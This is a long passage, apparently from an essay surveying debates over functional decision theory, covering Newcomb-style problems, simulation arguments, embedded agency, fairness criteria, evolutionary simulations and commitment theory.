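The author answers that such a model only finds patterns in the agent's System 1, the psychologists' name for fast, automatic thinking, and doesn't predict the agent as a whole. She can stop relying on System 1 whenever she likes, for example by rolling dice. If a predictor of this kind filled Newcomb's boxes, the author would take both. The author compares an agent who can use only System 1 to people who walk in circles in the desert because one of their steps is slightly longer than the other. Somebody could predict and exploit this, but it may be a quirk of their bodies with no relevance to decision theory.

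This answer works better for rock paper scissors than for Newcomb's problem. In rock paper scissors, an opponent who can predict the agent will beat her, so she has a good reason to use dice. In Newcomb's problem, she gets the million if the predictor foresees that she will take one box, so she has no reason to escape prediction. Her ability to use dice is also irrelevant if she never uses them, because she is then as easy to predict as an agent without dice.

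The same reader noticed that if she takes both boxes because she thinks the predictor is incompetent, he can correctly predict this without knowing much about her. The author objects that such a predictor couldn't achieve 99% accuracy, and that if he could, people would have to one-box whenever anyone claimed to be able to predict them. The reader grants that the situation is tricky, because an agent might outwit a poor predictor by looking as if she will take one box and then taking both, and nobody has a good formal account of this contest. The problem doesn't arise with a very good predictor.

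The author concedes that the predictions needn't be very accurate. This weakens the argument more than it seems to, because the predictors that can work with a narrow channel of information about the agent are mostly rough ones. If predicting slightly better than chance is enough, an agent's decision can matter to a forecast even when her world contains no model of her code.

The author could still reply that much of this dependence is ordinary causation. Suppose an agent outside the world plays Newcomb's game once a day for a hundred days, and each day the closed box contains the million only if she took one box the day before. On each of the first ninety-nine days, one-boxing costs her $1,000 and causes her to find $1,000,000 the next day, so both a CDT agent and an FDT agent would take one box. They could disagree only on the last day, and only if the FDT agent thinks her decision then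 is the same as her decision the day before. This is doubtful, since she knows there is no next day. AIXI could also learn to play this game well, because its model of the environment allows its observations to depend on its earlier actions.

Demski and Garrabrant's video game player, Alexei, can hold in his head every game he might be playing. A game that contained a complete working copy of him would be too big for that, so the author is right that an agent idealised in this way never meets a faithful simulation of herself. But the game can still include a crude model of Alexei based on which buttons he presses. Such a model doesn't make him smaller than the game or made of the same stuff, so if we called him embedded because of it, "embedded" would mean little more than "predictable".

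### Predicting without simulating

The conclusion about simulations requires a predictor whose model of the agent might be having the experience she is having now, and many predictors don't use such a model. Someone can predict that the sum of 6288 and 1048 will end in 6 by adding 8 and 8, without working out the other digits. Similarly, someone predicting a Newcomb choice needs to know only whether the agent will take one box or two. He might prove this from a description of her program, or infer it from a few facts about her character. If his evidence is a page of notes on what she has said about decision theory, she can be confident that she isn't his model of her, because notes don't have experiences.

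A defender could say that any sufficiently accurate model is a simulation in the relevant sense. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers this possibility. Perhaps whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. An agent who believes that a prediction will match her act exactly might then treat the prediction as an exact copy of herself, and think that she may be an entity in the predictor's mind.

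This is a substantial philosophical claim that doesn't follow from embeddedness. A model can match someone's choices while differing from her in nearly everything else. It could even want the opposite of what she wants, if it also chose the opposite of what would satisfy it. *Addressing Decision Theory's Simulation Problem* suggests that a theory of simulation might come from understanding what it is for an agent to think of something as external to itself, but does not develop the idea.

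### What follows if the agent may be the simulation

Suppose the predictor does simulate the agent, and that she can't tell whether she is the simulation. This uncertainty gives a CDT agent a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If she is in the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the closed box. If she is the real agent, one-boxing costs her $1,000. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, one-boxing is better by

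0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

It remains better as long as she thinks there is more than one chance in 1,001 that she is in the simulation.

An imperfect predictor complicates her estimate. Suppose he tosses a fair coin and fills the box at random if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he simulates her and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. His forecasts are right 75% of the time, and someone choosing a policy in advance would compare $750,000 for one-boxing with $251,000 for two-boxing. Once the agent faces the boxes, she has to estimate the probability that she is the simulation. Some philosophers would say 1/4, because the coin is fair and, if it landed tails, she is equally likely to be either copy. Others would say 1/3, because over many trials a third of the agents in her position are simulations. One-boxing has better expected effects on both views, by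 $249,250 on the first and about $332,667 on the second.

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this method can always make CDT agree with the policy an agent would have chosen in advance. One of their examples involves Dorothea and her twin Theodora, who play a prisoner's dilemma in which Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first occasion. In one version, if Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

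F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora doesn't simulate anybody, but she behaves exactly as she would if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, copied the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Over two decisions, that would make six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. If Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being one of the simulations, CDT can endorse the policy she would have chosen in advance.

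The result is elegant, but it's hard to see why Dorothea should believe she is probably in her sister's head. Cooper and colleagues extend the method to every case in which the other party's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy. When it changes abruptly, as with a predictor who fills the box only for people certain to take just that box, the method may fail. They show that in some such cases, no reasonable way of assigning these probabilities always makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

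This work also shows that the simulation argument has little to do with FDT. As Cooper and colleagues explain, an agent who may be a simulation influences either her physical choice or the prediction, but not both. In FDT and similar theories, the agent treats her decision as settling both, whether or not she could be the simulation. An FDT agent who is certain that she is real therefore still takes one box. An agent who takes one box only because she may be in the predictor's simulation is following CDT with an unusual belief about where she is.

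### The simulation argument in Bomb*

Bomb* shows that the two kinds of reasoning can come apart. Let s be the agent's probability that she is Omega's simulation, and suppose that cleaning up after the glitter bomb is as bad for her as losing $100 and dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. If she is the simulation, taking Left saves the real agent the cleaning. If she is real, taking Left kills her. On causal grounds, she should take Left only if

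s × $100 > (1 − s) × $1,000,000,

which means that s must be above about 99.99%. In Newcomb's problem, a 0.1% chance of being the simulation was enough to change CDT's advice. In Bomb*, a 0.1% chance of being real is enough to make CDT recommend Right.

Whether s is high enough depends on what she is disposed to do. The table assumes that Omega simulates her once, shows the simulation a bomb, and makes any mistake only afterwards.

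| What she would do on seeing a bomb | Chance that the real agent sees one | Probability that she is the simulation | Better act on causal grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Right | Almost 1 | About 1/2 | Right |
| Take Left | One in a trillion trillion | Almost 1 | Left |

If she would take Right, the simulated agent and the real one both see a bomb. She could easily be either, so taking Left is far too dangerous. If she would take Left, the real agent hardly ever sees a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation and can take Left safely. The essay's argument that she must be in a simulation therefore works only for someone already disposed to take Left. An agent disposed to take Right needs no special explanation for the bomb, because Omega predicted her correctly.

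Even the agent who would take Left may be facing one of Omega's rare errors, which is the case critics ask about. FDT's own calculation has only one stable answer. It compares the two outputs before determining which agent she is, and recommends Left.

### Knowing that one is real

According to the essay, a critic can't ask what the agent should do if she is in the real situation, because an embedded agent could never know that she was. But knowing that one's whole universe isn't a simulation is different from knowing that one isn't in Omega's simulation of this particular choice. To know the second, the agent doesn't have to be bigger than the universe and needs only some evidence about Omega's method or some difference between the simulated room and the real one.

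Suppose the real boxes carry a red stamp and the agent knows that Omega's simulation left it out, so she can tell that she is real. If Omega's forecast doesn't depend on what she would do with stamped boxes, FDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and Right in Bomb*, just as it recommends Right in Bomb when the simulation showed an empty box. The stipulation is consistent, but it changes what depends on her decision.

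Bentham's Bulldog proposes a subtler difference, consciousness. He argues that he knows he isn't a simulated algorithm because he is conscious, and we can stipulate that the algorithm isn't. One of his readers replies that if he can notice this difference and it influences his decision, the simulation won't predict him well. Another thinks he is in effect denying that predictors are possible.

These replies depend on a distinction between being different from the simulation and acting on that difference. Suppose Bentham's Bulldog reasons that he is conscious, that he must therefore be real, and that he should take both boxes. If the unconscious simulation is accurate, it goes through corresponding steps, including the false belief that it is conscious, and also takes both boxes. The predictor then leaves the closed box empty, so Bentham's Bulldog gets only $1,000 even if he is right that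 he is real. If the simulation couldn't go through those steps, it would fail to predict people who reason as he does, and the problem would no longer include a reliable predictor.

Whether he can really tell from his consciousness that he is not the simulation is a question in the philosophy of mind. On the functional view that Cooper and colleagues mention, he might not be able to. If he can, that defeats the argument that a CDT agent should take one box because she may be the simulation, but it doesn't defeat FDT, since the forecast still depends on the function that she and the simulation both compute. If Omega instead predicts her by proving a theorem about what she would do on seeing a bomb, she can likewise know that she is real, and FDT still recommends Left in Bomb*. The embeddedness argument doesn't rule out this version of the case, so a defender of FDT has to accept the recommendation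 or reject the theory.

### Agents who care only about themselves

The argument that a CDT agent will one-box because she may be the simulation also depends on what she wants. Bentham's Bulldog objects that a self-interested simulation would care about itself, not about how much money a person outside receives. In that case, a selfish agent gains nothing by getting the closed box filled if she is the simulation, and loses $1,000 by one-boxing if she is real. A selfish CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, however likely she thinks it is that she is the simulation.

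One of his readers replies that he isn't selfish in this way. If he were in a simulation, he would want the version of himself outside to be happy too. He adds that FDT, like every other decision theory, becomes somewhat incoherent for agents who care only about whichever copy they happen to be. In his example, a man is about to be copied, and one of the two copies must then choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other copy. Before the copying, the man doesn't know which copy he will be, so he prefers an even chance of two scoops to an even chance of one. Afterwards, if he is the one choosing, he prefers the scoop for himself. A selfish CDT agent would therefore want to bind himself before the copying to a choice that he would later regret.

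How many copies an agent cares about can also change the answer to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor simulates her once and uses the result to fill boxes for 1,000 identical copies. She then has one chance in 1,001 of being the simulation. If she wants all the copies to be rich, one-boxing in the simulation is worth $1,000,000,000 to her, so she should take one box. If she counts the winnings of only one of them, it is worth $1,000,000, and her expected gain from one-boxing is

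(1 ÷ 1,001) × $1,000,000 − (1,000 ÷ 1,001) × $1,000 = $0.

If there are any more copies, she should take both boxes. An FDT agent doesn't need to settle this. If her function outputs "one box", each copy, including her, can expect $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

*Simulation argument meets decision theory* describes a game in which the choice creates the copies. A woman can press "sim" or "not sim". If she presses "sim", a computer creates a thousand copies of her, who face what seems to be the same choice but can't create any more copies. She gets 1 unit of utility for "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim", while each copy gets 0.2 for "sim" and 0.1 for "not sim". None of them cares about the others. Whether she is the original or a copy, she gets 0.1 more by pressing "sim". But if she learns that she has pressed it, she should think she is probably a copy, with an expected payoff of about 0.2. If she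 learns that she has pressed "not sim", she can infer that there are no copies and expect 0.9. An FDT agent can't decide until she knows whether she is trying to benefit the original woman, the average player or herself, whoever that is.

FDT can have this problem when copies have different roles. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who can each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, each agent who didn't gets $1,000,000, and volunteers get nothing. If the agents all see the same thing and can't randomise, they all make the same choice. Each loses $1 if they all volunteer and nothing if none do, so nobody should volunteer.

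Now suppose they have serial numbers. An agent who compares policies before learning her number can choose "volunteer only if I am number 1", which gives her an expected

0.999 × $1,000,000 − 0.001 × $1 = $998,999.999.

This is far better than nobody volunteering, but it requires number 1 to pay a dollar knowing that she will get nothing for it. She is in much the same position as the agent in Bomb*, although her sacrifice is tiny and makes 999 others rich. loops thinks that an FDT agent who compares acts would not volunteer, because she would treat the decisions of agents with other numbers as independent of hers. Agents who compare policies have another difficulty, since having number 2 volunteer would be just as good, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify how to break the tie.

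### What embeddedness adds for every theory

Being embedded causes problems for agents even when nobody has copied or predicted them. Demski and Garrabrant begin with the usual picture of choice, in which an agent has a function from acts to outcomes and picks the act with the best outcome. Alexei has such a function, because the game turns his button presses into pictures on a screen. An embedded agent doesn't, because she is part of the world and her choice is one of the facts about it. If she knows enough about herself, she may be able to work out what she will do, and then it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if she did something else.

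In their example, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If she is certain that she won't take the $5, she can't evaluate taking it by conditioning, because that would mean dividing 0 by 0. Likewise, an EDT agent who is certain that she will take the $1 bill instead of the $100 bill can't evaluate taking the $100.

A more surprising failure affects a program that chooses by proving theorems. The program is given its own code and the code of its simple universe, in which it receives whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. If it searches long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

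Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the program could prove P, it would take the $5, and the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because the program would not take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if P is provable, P is true, and the program can prove this. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The program therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

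The program never detects its mistake, because it never takes the $10 and observes the result. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly by making the program take the $5 whenever it finds a proof of this kind. If it could act on a proof in favour of either bill, its choice would depend on the order in which it searched for proofs.

This problem involves no predictor, copy or simulation, and all three decision theories recommend the $10. The difficulty is how an agent who knows her own program can represent the act she won't take. Intervening on that act instead of conditioning on it avoids dividing by its probability of zero, but requires a model of what the intervention would change. When she can deduce her act from her program, the model has to cover suppositions that contradict logic as well as ones that contradict the facts.

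jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, doubts that there could be such a model. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, jessicata argues that the problem is philosophical and not just technical. In jessicata's own, stronger opinion, there are no facts about what would be true if a program gave an output that it doesn't in fact give, so nobody can make FDT precise. If that is correct, FDT doesn't apply to embedded agents either.

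Alexei can easily imagine making a different choice because the rules of the game determine what it would show if he pressed another button. FDT's central supposition is hardest to interpret for an agent who can work out her own decision from facts about the world she is in, and the essay would reserve the theory for agents who are part of that world.

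## Which problems and which standard should judge FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that FDT agents get more of what they want. The argument doesn't rely on an account of what would be true if a decision function gave a different output, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't have. Whether FDT agents do get more of what they want depends on which problems they face and how one measures their success.

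Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT seems to match or beat its rivals in fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They say they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. They don't claim that FDT agents do best in every problem. No theory could guarantee that, because somebody can always reward people for following a different one.

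### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of alphabetical decision theory, the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. This is usually a terrible way to decide, but its followers would get rich if a reliable predictor paid exactly the people who used it. Two-boxers have long complained that Newcomb's problem likewise rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor pays anyone she expects to take one box, whatever that person's reasons, whereas the alphabetical predictor pays people for using a particular decision procedure. An agent can reasonably complain that she has no say in which decision procedure she has, but they think she can't make the same complaint about her actions.

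One way to apply this distinction is to ask what happens to someone who makes the same choice for a different reason. Suppose a man always takes one box because he dislikes carrying things, and the predictor foresees this. He gets the million, just as an FDT agent does. But the alphabetical predictor pays him nothing if he picks the alphabetically first act for any reason other than its place in the alphabet.

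A causal decision theorist can accept the distinction and still object. Newcomb's predictor rewards the predicted choice rather than the actual one, so anyone wrongly expected to take one box can get $1,001,000 by taking both. When the agent chooses, she cannot causally influence either the forecast or her own decision procedure.

An imitator would also do well in cases like Newcomb's Revenge, where people get a reward if they would two-box in the original Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases for a separate reason: the reward depends on behaviour in a different problem.

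So it matters where one problem ends and the next begins. Suppose an agent will face Newcomb's problem on Tuesday, and knows that on Monday a 99% accurate mind reader will pay her $1,000,000 if he expects her to take both boxes. If we treat the two days as a single problem, it seems fair, because its outcome depends on her behaviour in it. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 + $10,000 = $1,000,000 in expectation, and two-boxing is worth $11,000 + $990,000 = $1,001,000. An FDT agent who knows all this takes both boxes. She loses out only if the mind reader pays for what she would do in an ordinary Newcomb problem, with no such payment on offer.

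A game that Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote is harder to exclude, because its punishments depend only on what players do and not on how they decide. Someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. FDT agents always lose this game, while followers of CDT or EDT might win. For example, if each player presses button A or B and the copy presses A, anyone who presses A loses and anyone who presses B wins.

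Yudkowsky and Soares consider this game intuitively unfair. They think one should compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who must act differently from a copy of herself. But they admit they don't know how to convert one game into the other in a principled way, or whether every unfair problem has such a counterpart.

A defender of FDT could say that the players face different games. A CDT agent loses by pressing A and wins by pressing B, while an FDT agent loses whichever button she presses, because the copy would have pressed it too. But this relies on FDT's own notion of dependence. A causal decision theorist would say that the copy had already pressed A, so B was the winning button for everyone and the FDT agent failed to press it.

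The dog-walking case, in which Alice paid Fred more because FDT would tell him to return $9, raises the same difficulty. D, who devised it in a comment on Schwarz's blog, considers it fair by any normal definition because Alice doesn't respond to which theory Fred follows.

In his referee report, Schwarz asked what it means for an outcome to depend on the agent's behaviour. If it means that her behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that the outcome would have been different had she acted differently, causal decision theorists will accept the standard, but they will add that Newcomb's problem isn't fair either, because the payoff also depends on what the closed box holds, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but that reading seems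 to him tailored to FDT.

MacAskill likewise thinks that doing best in a class of problems is a weak argument for FDT if nobody can define the class or explain why it is interesting. He adds that claiming FDT does best in the standard cases begs the question, because the rival theories disagree about how to calculate an act's expected utility.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that they need a formal criterion of fairness and don't have one. Demski, who thinks their paper "dropped the ball here", suggests in a comment on MacAskill's critique that we start with single-player games that can be drawn as a tree. The tree shows every move and chance event, what the player knows at each point, and the payoff at the end of each branch. The player affects the result only through her moves. The tree therefore can't include a bonus for reasoning alphabetically, so unfair problems don't arise.

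This would also explain what is wrong with the game against the copy. The copy's button is a fixed fact in a CDT agent's tree, whereas an FDT agent in effect moves twice in hers, once as herself and once as the copy, without knowing which move she is making. But whoever draws the tree has to decide whether a copy's choice or a predictor's simulation counts as one of the agent's own moves, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree largely about that. Demski also acknowledges that these trees leave out games with several players, as well as uncertainty about logic, which was a large part of the motivation for FDT.

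### Ways of keeping score

Even people who agree on the problems may disagree about what counts as doing well in them. MacAskill collects passages from Yudkowsky and Soares that seem to use different standards. In some, they compare how much FDT agents and other agents gain over their lifetimes. In others, they imagine an agent who faces the same dilemma repeatedly and average her results. They also write about expected utility without saying when the agent should calculate it.

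The transparent Newcomb problem shows how much this matters. The table uses the usual sums and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Both agents take the $1,000 if they see that the other box is empty.

| How one keeps score | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings of an agent who sees the million | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Winnings of an agent who sees an empty box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
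| Average of these two situations, counted equally | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| Average over many agents who enter the problem | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Expected winnings before the prediction | $11,000 | $990,010 |

Nobody disputes the arithmetic, by which CDT does at least as well as FDT in each situation an agent can face, but FDT does about ninety times as well once one counts how often its followers face the better situation.

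In a comment below his post, Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a somewhat better test is to compare the theories across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He adds that he can't prove his test is the right one.

Demski prefers to calculate expected utility using the problem's prior, the probabilities that define the problem before the agent observes anything. In this example, the prior gives the same figures as the average over many agents, but it also applies to someone who faces the boxes only once. Demski's standard is clearer than the phrases MacAskill collected, but it doesn't give Schwarz a reason to change his mind. He denies that making a situation unlikely counts in favor of a choice when the agent is already in that situation.

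Judging a theory by its follower's whole lifetime makes the verdict depend on the world the follower lives in. Schwarz imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that will collect as much utility as possible over its life. He agrees that she should consider which situations the agent's dispositions will lead to. But if somebody in the agent's world gives FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents excellent ones, she shouldn't build an FDT agent.

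MacAskill makes a similar point about the beloved daughter whom Yudkowsky and Soares hope will adopt FDT. Suppose she is about to face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor has already filled the boxes. If her father doesn't know what the closed box holds, he should hope she is a one-boxer, but if he has looked inside, he should hope she takes both boxes, since she will then get $1,000 more. The daughter has the same evidence either way, so her father's hopes are a poor guide to what is rational for her. This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from parental hopes, but it also means that the hopes of MacAskill's better-informed father are no argument for two-boxing.

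Demski proposes choosing between the standards by asking whether a theory's followers would keep it. He accepts that CDT and EDT are each best by their own standard. But if their followers could choose a decision procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT, whereas a follower of FDT would keep it. This is the precommitment argument again, used as a reason to prefer one standard of success to another. A theory that its own followers would abandon does seem flawed, but stability can't be sufficient, because a rule that told people never to change their rule would also be stable. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* also casts doubt on FDT's own stability in some games with several players.

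James, the reader who questioned Schwarz's blackmail case, proposes treating thought experiments as unit tests, the small checks programmers run on code. One program would apply the decision theory to a problem and return a strategy, and another would score each strategy. A theory passes if its strategy gets the highest possible score. This would be useful because whoever wrote the scoring program would have to decide, for example, what a blackmailer does when he fails to predict his victim. James claims that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz answers that FDT is still too sketchy to turn into a program, and that somebody has to decide what counts as passing. He thinks FDT fails every test in his post. Scoring whole strategies also settles much of the dispute in advance, because it is close to Demski's standard.

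### FDT in a simulated population

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper tries to settle the dispute by experiment. He simulated FDT agents competing with other types of agent. In each generation, the agents played a game many times and the program added up their earnings. It then copied 1% of the agents, mostly high earners, and removed 1%, mostly low earners. It also changed 0.1% of the agents to a random type.

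The first game is a prisoner's dilemma for 10,000 agents. Each player gets 7 units if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. At the start, a third of the agents always cooperate, a third always defect, as CDT agents would, and a third follow FDT. Before each game, every agent gets a signal of her opponent's type, which is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent cooperates if she appears to be facing another FDT agent, because their choices then probably depend on the same function. Otherwise she defects, even against someone who always cooperates.

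In the first generation, an FDT agent can expect 6.8 units per game, compared with 6.1 for a defector and 3.1 for a cooperator. FDT agents eventually took over the population. When Topper lowered the signal's accuracy to 60%, cooperating no longer raised their expected payoff, so they always defected and spread at the same rate as the defectors. At about 65%, they eventually took over again. They also took over when he chose the payoffs at random and, with the help of mutations, when they started as a small minority. Without mutations, the defectors kept a majority of about nine to one over that minority.

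Topper then ran the transparent Newcomb problem with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. One box held 1,000 units, the other held 10,000 or nothing, and the predictor was right 99% of the time. FDT agents can expect 9,910 units and CDT agents 1,100, and, as expected, the FDT agents quickly took over, even when the whole population started with CDT. In six further runs with random payoffs and a predictor of random but better-than-chance accuracy, FDT agents quickly took over in three. If the predictor is too inaccurate for one-boxing to earn more, FDT agents take both boxes and earn the same as CDT agents.

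The last game has no predictor. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. In a population with equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average. Over many generations, the random guessers nearly disappeared, and the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

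This result depends heavily on how Topper programmed the CDT agents, who ignore one another when they estimate the average. CDT doesn't require this. A CDT agent thinks her guess doesn't influence other CDT agents' guesses, but she can still predict that they will reason as she does. If the CDT agents made this prediction, both groups would guess 20, and both would be right. Topper admits that his CDT agents are somewhat shallow, but he expects that any causal model they made of one another would be imperfect.

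The prisoner's dilemma is also a doubtful test by Yudkowsky and Soares's own definition of fairness. The signal shows an agent's type, not what she will do. FDT agents would usually defect against someone who followed the same pattern of cooperating and defecting for a different reason and had a different signal, so they reward one another partly for how they decide. The simulation also leaves out EDT agents, who would have their own reason to cooperate with someone who probably decides as they do. FDT's success there therefore can't show that it is better than EDT.

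The transparent boxes are a fairer test, but a causal decision theorist can accept the result without changing her view. The program gives agents offspring according to their average earnings, and Schwarz already agrees that people who leave the $1,000 behind earn more on average. He denies that this makes their choice rational. Topper writes that he would rather see the issue settled empirically than by philosophical argument, but running the program for more generations could not show that Schwarz is wrong.

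The simulations better support a claim about how such behaviour might arise. If people can judge one another's intentions fairly well, natural selection could favour those who keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them. Topper suggests that norms such as honour may have arisen this way. Schwarz thinks that evolution could have produced similar behaviour by making people proud and concerned for others, and Topper's simulations include no such agents.

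### Right acts and useful procedures

MacAskill suspects that the two sides use different standards because they are answering different questions. Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of deciding what to do. In chess, a player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she would play better by following advice such as not bringing her queen out too early than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, act utilitarians believe the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but they may do more good by following simple rules about honesty and kindness than by trying to calculate which act that is.

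CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness for acts. As MacAskill reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime, and call an act right if it follows that procedure. He therefore finds it odd that they treat FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Schmied quotes, also suspects that much of the disagreement is about what decision theory is for and what words such as "right" mean.

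MacAskill doesn't think FDT succeeds if it is a proposal for the best decision procedure. No human brain could carry out the calculations of FDT, CDT or EDT at every moment. He expects the best procedure, for a person or an AI, to be much messier than any of them and to depend on the agent's surroundings and computing power.

MacAskill's alternative is global CDT, which evaluates acts, characters, rules and everything else by their expected effects. A global causal decision theorist can say that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act, at least if the other player would spend any winnings badly. She can also say that the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates, because others can often tell what she is like and will give her more chances to cooperate.

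In his reply to MacAskill, Demski points out that we can also evaluate the output of an agent's algorithm in a given situation. In Bomb, the predictor runs the same algorithm, so changing the output to "Left" would also change his prediction. Even a global causal decision theorist should therefore say that "Left" is the best output, although she thinks that taking Right is the best act. The agent can't follow both recommendations, because she normally does what her algorithm outputs. Demski thinks these levels of evaluation should agree, so that the best procedures lead to the best policies and the best policies to the best acts. A defender of global CDT can answer that the agent is choosing an act, so she should follow the recommendation about acts.

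Global CDT also doesn't endorse every disposition that an FDT agent has, because a disposition can have effects only after somebody acquires it. In Bomb, once the predictor is dead, becoming the sort of person who takes Left would do the agent no good.

In a footnote, Schmied describes a bet like Vaniver's but with a deterministic coin, so if it lands tails, it could never have landed heads. Someone who had thought about such bets in advance might have decided to pay if she lost. But if she first considers them after learning the result, she has no reason under global CDT to become someone who pays, because the other outcome was never possible. Schmied objects that dispositions formed in advance can't cover situations people never anticipated.

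### Commitment theory

Schmied would rather keep FDT's advice and give up the claim that following it is rational. He starts with a predictor who threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless the agent pays $100. Everyone agrees that she should commit in advance to refusing, if she can. Since she can't foresee every situation of this kind, he suggests a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this the great commitment and thinks everyone should make it as soon as possible, because it is good by definition.

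Commitment theory studies what the great commitment covers. Schmied describes it as a companion to decision theory. Decision theorists study which choices are rational, while commitment theorists study how people should force their future selves to be irrational. He compares the great commitment to telling oneself at night to get up early, which can work even if one doesn't feel like it in the morning.

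Schmied illustrates this with a long monologue by the agent in Bomb*. She panics, works out what she would have committed to, and cries. She reaches for the harmless glitter bomb but can't bring herself to take it. She takes Left and burns to death because she doesn't want to betray her past self. The story makes it easier to imagine a real person acting as FDT recommends, but he admits that whether people could keep such a commitment when their lives were at stake is an empirical question.

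The claim that the commitment is good by definition is doubtful. A commitment usually helps because someone responds to it. If Omega made his prediction before the agent committed, her commitment can't influence it, and under CDT she has no reason to let the commitment cover his boxes. Schmied replies that practically nobody has a predictor in her past who was accurate enough for this to matter. That reply is reasonable for real people, but the agent in Bomb* may well have had such a predictor.

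It can also be unclear which commitments would have been good to make. One of Schmied's readers wonders whether he has just committed himself to demanding $9 whenever somebody offers to split $10. That commitment would work very well if the other player gave in, but if both players had made it, neither would get anything. Another reader was disturbed to find himself trying to make the great commitment as he read, while part of his mind protested that doing so without thinking it through would be extremely stupid. His reaction seems sensible, since Schmied says that researchers are still working out what the commitment covers.

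The great commitment is also not enough to reproduce FDT's advice about twins. It concerns whether to stick to a plan after learning something new, but as Schmied acknowledges, the agent also needs to know what depends on her choice. If she considers only what her commitment would cause, she will commit to defecting against her twin, unless the twin is a copy made after she committed. To reach FDT's verdict, she has to reason about dependence as FDT or EDT recommends.

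Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objects to the whole approach in a comment below Schmied's essay. He thinks it is more important to understand what "rational" means than to make the theory's advice easier to accept. Until someone has ruled out the simpler view that people should always do what is rational, he doesn't want to concede that they should force their future selves to be irrational. He considers finding such a view a central aim of this kind of decision theory. Schmied suggests that rationality might instead have two parts, one concerning decisions and one concerning commitments. Dai worries that accepting the theory on these terms will leave people more confused about rationality in the long run.

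Schmied partly agrees with him. He offers commitment theory mainly to start a conversation with sceptics, and he thinks it ultimately fails. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which introduces a series of essays beginning with commitment theory, he argues that the full theory doesn't make sense without metaphysical commitments, which he goes on to defend.

### Advice for designers

If a defender of FDT accepts that it is only a theory about how to design agents or which commitments to make, Bomb is no longer a counterexample. An engineer who builds an agent before the predictor examines it can reasonably make it take Left, and MacAskill can agree while maintaining that an agent who sees the bomb should take Right. Many disputes about blackmail and hitchhikers would end the same way.

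But the engineer may not need FDT. If she judges designs by their expected effects, she will build a machine that refuses to pay blackmailers who inspect it later, but she has no reason to make it refuse the researcher in retrocausal blackmail, who obtained the code before she began. She would want a machine that follows FDT in every case only if she already judged her own choices by something like FDT. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about what happens to others.

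This restriction also gives up much of what Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show. They suggest that FDT may be the correct normative theory of rational choice, and they recommend it to agents who are already standing in front of the boxes. Such an agent can ask whether to keep her commitment. If she can't break it, she has nothing to decide. If she can, FDT's followers will say she has good reason to take Left even if she never made a commitment, while CDT's followers will say the commitment matters only if breaking it would have bad effects. Schmied's agent says that she would hate herself for taking the other box. A causal decision theorist could count this as a bad effect, but it would justify taking Left only if it were worse for her than burning to death.
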